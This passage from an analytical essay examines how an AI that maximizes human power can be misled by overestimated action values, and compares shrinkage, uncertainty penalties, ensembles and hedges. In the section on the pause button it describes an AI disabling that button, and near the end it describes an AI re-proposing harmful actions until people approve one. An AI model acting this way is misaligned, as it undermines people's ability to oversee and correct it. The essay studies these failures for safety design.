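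The floor also drops when the AI makes mistakes, because the AI compares each new action with the level of power that previous losses have left. If each of 50 actions reduces people's power by 0.1 bits and the AI fails to predict this, all 50 pass and people lose 5 bits in total. Heitzig and Potham also mention a floor fixed at the initial level of long-term power. This would stop the gradual decline once the AI noticed it, but they warn that such constraints may be impossible to satisfy.

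## Correcting and penalizing uncertain estimates

The limits on selection described so far leave the AI's estimates of human power unchanged. The AI can also correct each estimate for its likely error before it compares actions. Shrinkage does this by pulling the estimate toward a prior expectation:

m + k · (V − m), with k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here V is the original estimate and m is the effect the AI expects before evaluating the action. As in the earlier derivation, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and σ is that of the errors, but σ can now differ between actions. The correction can therefore change which action the AI picks, as an example with m = 0 and τ = 1 bit shows.

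| Action | Estimate | Error σ | k | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.8 | 1.6 bits |
| Novel | 4 bits | 3 bits | 0.1 | 0.4 bits |

Smith and Winkler call such corrections "disciplined skepticism" and show that they remove the average disappointment. An action's corrected estimate is its average true effect, given everything the AI has observed. This also holds for the action the AI chooses, because the choice depends only on those observations. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that, for the same reason, choosing by corrected estimates gives results at least as good on average as choosing by the original ones.

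Shrinkage also helps when the AI compares an uncertain action with a well-understood one. In the earlier example where acting at all takes 2.5 bits from people, shrinkage lowers the best action's estimate from 3.5 bits to 1.8, so the AI correctly does nothing.

*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) shows that an estimate corrected by shrinkage is right on average for a given original estimate but biased for a given true effect, and that the reverse holds for the original estimate. With k = 0.8, for example, an action with a true effect of 2 bits gets a corrected estimate of only 1.6 bits on average. The AI knows its original estimate but not the true effect, so it needs the corrected one.

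### Whether a Bayesian AI is immune

The proof of this result assumes that the AI has the right prior and knows how large its errors are, so an AI that reasons by Bayes' rule can still be subject to the optimizer's curse. If the AI wrongly puts the novel action's error at 0.5 bits, it shrinks the estimate only to 3.2 bits and chooses that action, whose true effect averages 0.4 bits.

A prior that is too wide causes a similar problem. Suppose the AI compares 100 actions whose true effects and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1 bit, but it believes that true effects have a standard deviation of 3 bits. On average, it then shrinks the highest estimate from 3.5 bits to 3.2, although the true effect of that action averages 1.8 bits.

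The AI could try to learn the prior from its own estimates with a hierarchical model. Smith and Winkler use such models, and so does a paper that Gelman co-wrote a year later. However, the AI can learn only the sum τ² + σ² from the spread of its estimates. In the last example the sum is 2, which fits τ = σ = 1 but also τ = 1.32 and σ = 0.5. The AI would keep half of the estimated gain in the first case and 88% in the second. To tell the two cases apart, it needs independent evidence about its errors.

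Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post that presents the Bayesian solution, disagreed about whether that solution is enough. One objected that the corrected estimates would have the same problem. This is too pessimistic, because with a correct prior there is no disappointment on average. Another hoped that a superintelligence would judge its own reliability better than people do. A third replied that the world will always be more complex than any model of it. This is why the proof can't guarantee that the remaining error would be small, though it doesn't follow that the error would be large.

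Even a correct prior can fail if the AI evaluates the same action repeatedly and keeps only the best result. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, distinguish a company that tests many different product changes and launches the best ones, which needs only a good prior, from a company that tests one change many times and looks only at the successful tests, which needs a further correction. An AI that runs ten simulations of an action and keeps the best result is like the second company, and should use all ten results instead. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 bit, the best result is 1.5 bits too high on average. Halving it, as would be right for a single simulation with τ = 1, still leaves an average overestimate of 0.8 bits.

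Mudd and colleagues tested shrinkage on 167 experiments at Meta, each of which had a replication. Uniform shrinkage reduced the average error by 12%, and letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments reduced it by 21%. Their method allows for occasional very large true effects, so it shrinks extreme results less. Shrinking them less is dangerous if the extreme values are mostly errors, as in the trap example, where a harmful action looks 10 bits better than doing nothing. Mudd and colleagues could check their estimates against the replications, but an AI that estimates human power mostly lacks such a check.

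Shrinkage may not stop the AI from choosing the trap, even if the AI knows that the trap's estimate is unreliable. All the other actions in that example have an estimate of 0. With a prior mean of 0, shrinkage pulls the trap's estimate toward 0 but never below it, so the trap remains the highest-rated action. If the AI instead expects unfamiliar actions to do harm, for example with a prior mean of −1 bit and τ = 1 bit, the trap's corrected estimate becomes negative once the AI puts the original estimate's error above about 3.2 bits.

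### Subtracting a penalty

An uncertainty penalty can push an estimate below zero without a pessimistic prior. The AI rates each action by

V − λ · u

where u measures its uncertainty about the action and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the original estimates in the table above and u equal to the error, the familiar action overtakes the novel one when λ exceeds 0.8. When λ exceeds 4, both ratings are negative and the AI does nothing.

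Penalizing uncertain estimates became common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data without trying anything out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a learned world model can predict nonexistent rewards in unfamiliar situations. Two methods from 2020 address this problem. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward, and MOReL makes the agent plan as if leaving familiar situations brought a large penalty.

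Researchers usually measure uncertainty by training several models, called an ensemble, and checking how much their predictions differ. According to *UNIQ* (2026), the models tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on unfamiliar ones, but the scale of the disagreement depends on the task. If the measured uncertainty is only half the true error, the λ needed to reverse the ranking in the table rises from 0.8 to 1.6. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that penalties reduce overestimation but require careful tuning. Its method trains several policies with different degrees of caution and chooses among them depending on the situation.

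A stricter alternative is to rate each action by the worst result that any plausible model predicts. The designer then has to decide which models count as plausible. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* shows that data can sometimes determine this. In a simulated investment problem with 40 assets and 100 observations, Iyengar, Lam and Wang used a formula for the average overestimate to choose how wide a range of models to guard against, and the width they chose was the best. The formula requires observed outcomes, so it would be hard to apply to human power.

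These methods avoid the trap only if enough models in the ensemble predict the loss. Suppose some models correctly predict a loss of 5 bits, the rest predict a gain of 10 bits, and all rate doing nothing at 0.

| Share of models that recognize the trap | Average estimate | Standard deviation | λ needed to reject the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 bits | 7.5 bits | 0.33 |
| 20% | 7.0 bits | 6.0 bits | 1.2 |
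| 1% | 9.85 bits | 1.5 bits | 6.6 |
| 0% | 10 bits | 0 bits | none is enough |

A worst-case rule rejects the trap in the first three rows, but no penalty or worst-case rule can help in the last row, because the models agree.

### When the models share a mistake

The more actions an AI searches, the more likely it is to find a trap that every model in an ensemble misses. Suppose each model has an independent 20% chance of recognizing any given trap. Five models then have a 33% chance of all missing it. If the AI searches 100,000 actions, of which ten are traps, there is a 98% chance that at least one trap gets past all five models. With 20 models the chance falls to 11%, but it returns to nearly 100% if the AI searches ten million actions and traps are equally common among them. Even under a worst-case rule, any trap that all the models miss still gets 10 bits.

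Real models are rarely independent, because they are trained on similar data with similar methods. In the refugee example of Bastani and colleagues, even models trained on separate data predict the same nonexistent gain. Bastani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the models can become almost identical and highly accurate on past cases while the false gain remains. The models then disagree least where the data are too thin to show whether the gain is real.

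They also simulated a check from published research on refugee placement, which retrains the model on random resamples of the data. The retrained models' estimated gains were large and stable, even though the true gain was zero. In their survey of management research, 19 of the 53 papers that relied on model predictions cited this kind of stability to support their results.

Worst-case choice fails in the same way if the true model is not among the plausible ones. In the earlier dosing example, the benefit collapses near the full dose, but the decision-maker considers only straight lines through zero. Every line with a positive slope makes the full dose look best, so the decision-maker still chooses it when preparing for the least favorable of these lines. Three of the 53 papers used worst-case methods. Bastani and colleagues say these methods assume that the type of model is right.

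More caution may not always make reinforcement learning safer. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that prediction errors in unfamiliar regions usually coincide with high measured uncertainty, but that penalizing uncertainty often worsens performance when the measurement is inaccurate. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies language models that first learn from recorded data and then train on new answers, with an ensemble of three reward models supplying the reward. More cautious training in the first stage led to more exploitation of the reward in the second. This does not show that penalizing uncertainty during the second stage would fail.

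### Risk inside the model and doubt about the model

In Heitzig and Potham's metric, ζ already penalizes unreliable goals and ρ penalizes uncertain futures. Both use the world model's probabilities, so if the model predicts with certainty that a trap will add 10 bits, raising ζ or ρ doesn't help because there is no risk to penalize.

In the earlier door example, the person has 0.32 bits of power under a model in which the door jams half the time. Suppose the AI instead has two equally plausible models, one in which the door always opens and the person has 1 bit, and another in which it never opens and they have 0. The average is 0.5 bits, although the door is just as likely to open as before. The AI's designers therefore have to decide how it should combine models.

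The metric suggests a way to do this. To rate an action, Heitzig and Potham average 2^(−L) over the states that may follow, where L is long-term power, and then take the negative logarithm. They do not discuss averaging over several world models, but the AI could treat the question of which model is right as one more chance event. Suppose the models' values of L are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ. Since 2^(−L) equals e^(−L · ln 2), its average is

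e^(−m · ln 2 + (ln 2)² · σ²/2)

Taking the negative logarithm to base 2 gives

m − (ln 2) · σ²/2

The AI therefore subtracts about 0.35 bits when σ = 1 bit, 1.4 bits when σ = 2, and 3.1 bits when σ = 3. This penalty needs no separate λ. It grows with the square of σ, so it is small unless the uncertainty is large. In the first table, the familiar action has an uncertainty of 0.45 bits after shrinkage, so the penalty lowers its rating from 1.6 to 1.5 bits. The novel action has an uncertainty of 0.95 bits, so its rating falls from 0.4 to 0.1 bits.

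Averaging 2^(−L) protects against the trap better than this formula suggests, because a predicted loss counts for much more than a predicted gain. A model that predicts a loss of 5 bits contributes 32 to the average, while doing nothing contributes 1, so the AI rejects the trap if more than about 3% of the models predict that loss. If only 1% do, the trap's rating falls from 10 bits to 1.6, which is still enough for the AI to choose it.

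The same property makes the AI vulnerable to badly pessimistic models. A model with a weight of 1 in 1,000 can rule out an action by predicting a loss of 10 bits, whatever gain the other models predict. An ensemble would need to limit how much a poorly supported model can influence the result.

### Allowing for the AI's own failure

Heitzig and Potham also propose a hedge against the AI's own failure, a danger its world model might leave out. In the first version, the AI assumes that at every step it has a probability δ of breaking down, temporarily or permanently, after which it does nothing. They suggest a δ larger than 1 − γ_r, which means more than 1% per step if γ_r = 0.99. The assumption is meant to keep people from becoming too dependent on the AI.

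Suppose the AI can help people in two ways, with ξ = η = 1. The first gives them 10 bits of power while the AI works but leaves them with 2 bits if it breaks down. The second gives them 9 bits while it works and leaves them with 8 if it breaks down. An AI that expects never to fail prefers the first by 1 bit. With a 2% chance of permanent failure per step, it prefers the second by 5.7 bits. Even a 1 in 20,000 chance per step makes it prefer the second.

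The hedge also makes it safer for people to pause the AI. Under the corrected condition for the pause button, an AI that provides the first kind of help disables the button if people press it more than 0.4% of the time. With the second kind, people lose only 1 bit when they pause the AI, and it leaves the button enabled however often they press it.

In the second version, the AI assumes that it may become permanently corrupted and start reducing human power. This gives it a reason not to acquire abilities that it could turn against people once corrupted. To calculate the effect, Heitzig and Potham reverse the sign of P in corrupted states and the sign of L when the AI passes from a normal state to a corrupted one.

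This calculation is flawed because L includes a constant that depends on the discount factor, about −6.6 bits at γ_r = 0.99, and reversing the sign of L turns it into +6.6. With η = 1, people who keep 10 bits of power forever have an L of 3.4. If a corrupted AI reduces them to 0 bits forever, the rule gives 6.6, so corruption looks like an improvement. Designers could avoid this by working out what a corrupted AI would do and then rating the results with the ordinary formula.

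Neither version protects people from an AI that works as designed but has a wrong world model. Such an AI doesn't stop or turn against people, and it may choose the trap while trying to help them.

### What caution costs

If all new actions are equally uncertain, a penalty makes them look worse relative to familiar actions and inaction without changing their order. Among the 100 actions with a standard deviation of 1 bit for both effects and errors, the best one after shrinkage has an expected effect of 1.8 bits and a remaining uncertainty of 0.7 bits. With λ = 3, its rating is negative, so the AI does nothing and people miss out on an average gain of 1.8 bits.

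*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2025) shows how a penalty can also prevent learning. An agent chooses between two options on each of 100 turns. The first option gives a reward half the time, and the recorded data cover only that option. The ensemble of models was about ten times as uncertain about the second option, so an agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty never tries it. An agent that maximizes its average result over all plausible models tries the second option briefly and keeps choosing it if it turns out better. This agent does slightly worse than the penalized agent when the second option is bad and much better when it is good.

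Ni and colleagues built a full algorithm on this principle and tested it on 33 standard datasets. Overall, it performed about as well as the leading cautious methods. It set new records on seven datasets, and its advantage was clearest where the recorded behavior was poor. The algorithm still used disagreement between models, but only to decide when to stop a simulation, not to lower the simulation's score. Simulations ran for 64 to 512 steps, and this length helped because the agent relied less on its estimate of what comes afterward, where overestimates accumulate.

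These results are a good argument against very large penalties, but they come from tasks in which a failed attempt does little harm. Trying an unfamiliar action on people may do permanent harm. Averaging over models can account for this risk if some of the models predict the harm.

Penalties have another drawback for an AI that aims to increase human power. There is often less data on people with little power, so a penalty tends to direct help toward people the AI knows more about. In the earlier example of two people with 1 and 5 bits of power, an extra bit raises the aggregate P by 0.92 if it goes to the weaker person and by 0.04 if it goes to the stronger. Suppose the AI's uncertainty about these effects is 1 bit and 0.02 bits, respectively. With λ = 1, the ratings are −0.08 and +0.02, so the AI helps the stronger person, contrary to the purpose of P.

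Shrinkage is less likely to cause this reversal. If the AI halves the predicted gain for the weaker person, the expected rise in P is still about 0.47, more than ten times the rise from helping the stronger person. A penalty may be justified where an error could cause ruin, but if the AI applies one as a general rule, it withholds help from the people the objective is supposed to put first.

### Testing and asking first

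The AI can avoid some of these drawbacks by reducing its uncertainty before it acts. In the first table, the novel action looks worse than the familiar one after shrinkage, but has about a 10% chance of being better than the familiar action's expected 1.6 bits. Learning the novel action's true effect before choosing would gain about 0.05 bits on average, so a test is worthwhile if it reduces people's power by less than that. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends examining the most promising options most closely and penalizing only the uncertainty that remains.

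However, an AI that calculates the value of testing from its own uncertainty will not test the trap. If it is certain that the trap adds 10 bits, it will calculate that a test has no value. Designers would need a rule requiring checks on very highly rated actions even when the AI is confident.

Some parts of an estimate are easy to check. For example, the AI can try a door before telling anyone that it opens. It is harder to learn how people would pursue goals they don't have. Volunteers could try to reach assigned goals, as in usability tests, but they may behave differently when the goal is their own. Dangerous or irreversible choices can't be tested this way.

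The AI can also ask people before it acts. In Heitzig and Potham's confirmation example, it asks because the person may have given the wrong command, not because its own model may be wrong. Asking can catch both kinds of error if people understand the proposed action well enough to judge it.

The protection weakens if the AI keeps making proposals. Suppose people recognize a trap 80% of the time. If the AI proposes one trap and accepts the answer, they approve it 20% of the time. If it has found ten traps and proposes them one at a time until people approve one, the chance that they approve a trap is 89%, assuming their judgments are independent. A refusal should therefore also lower the AI's estimates of similar actions, so that it is less likely to keep proposing traps until people approve one.
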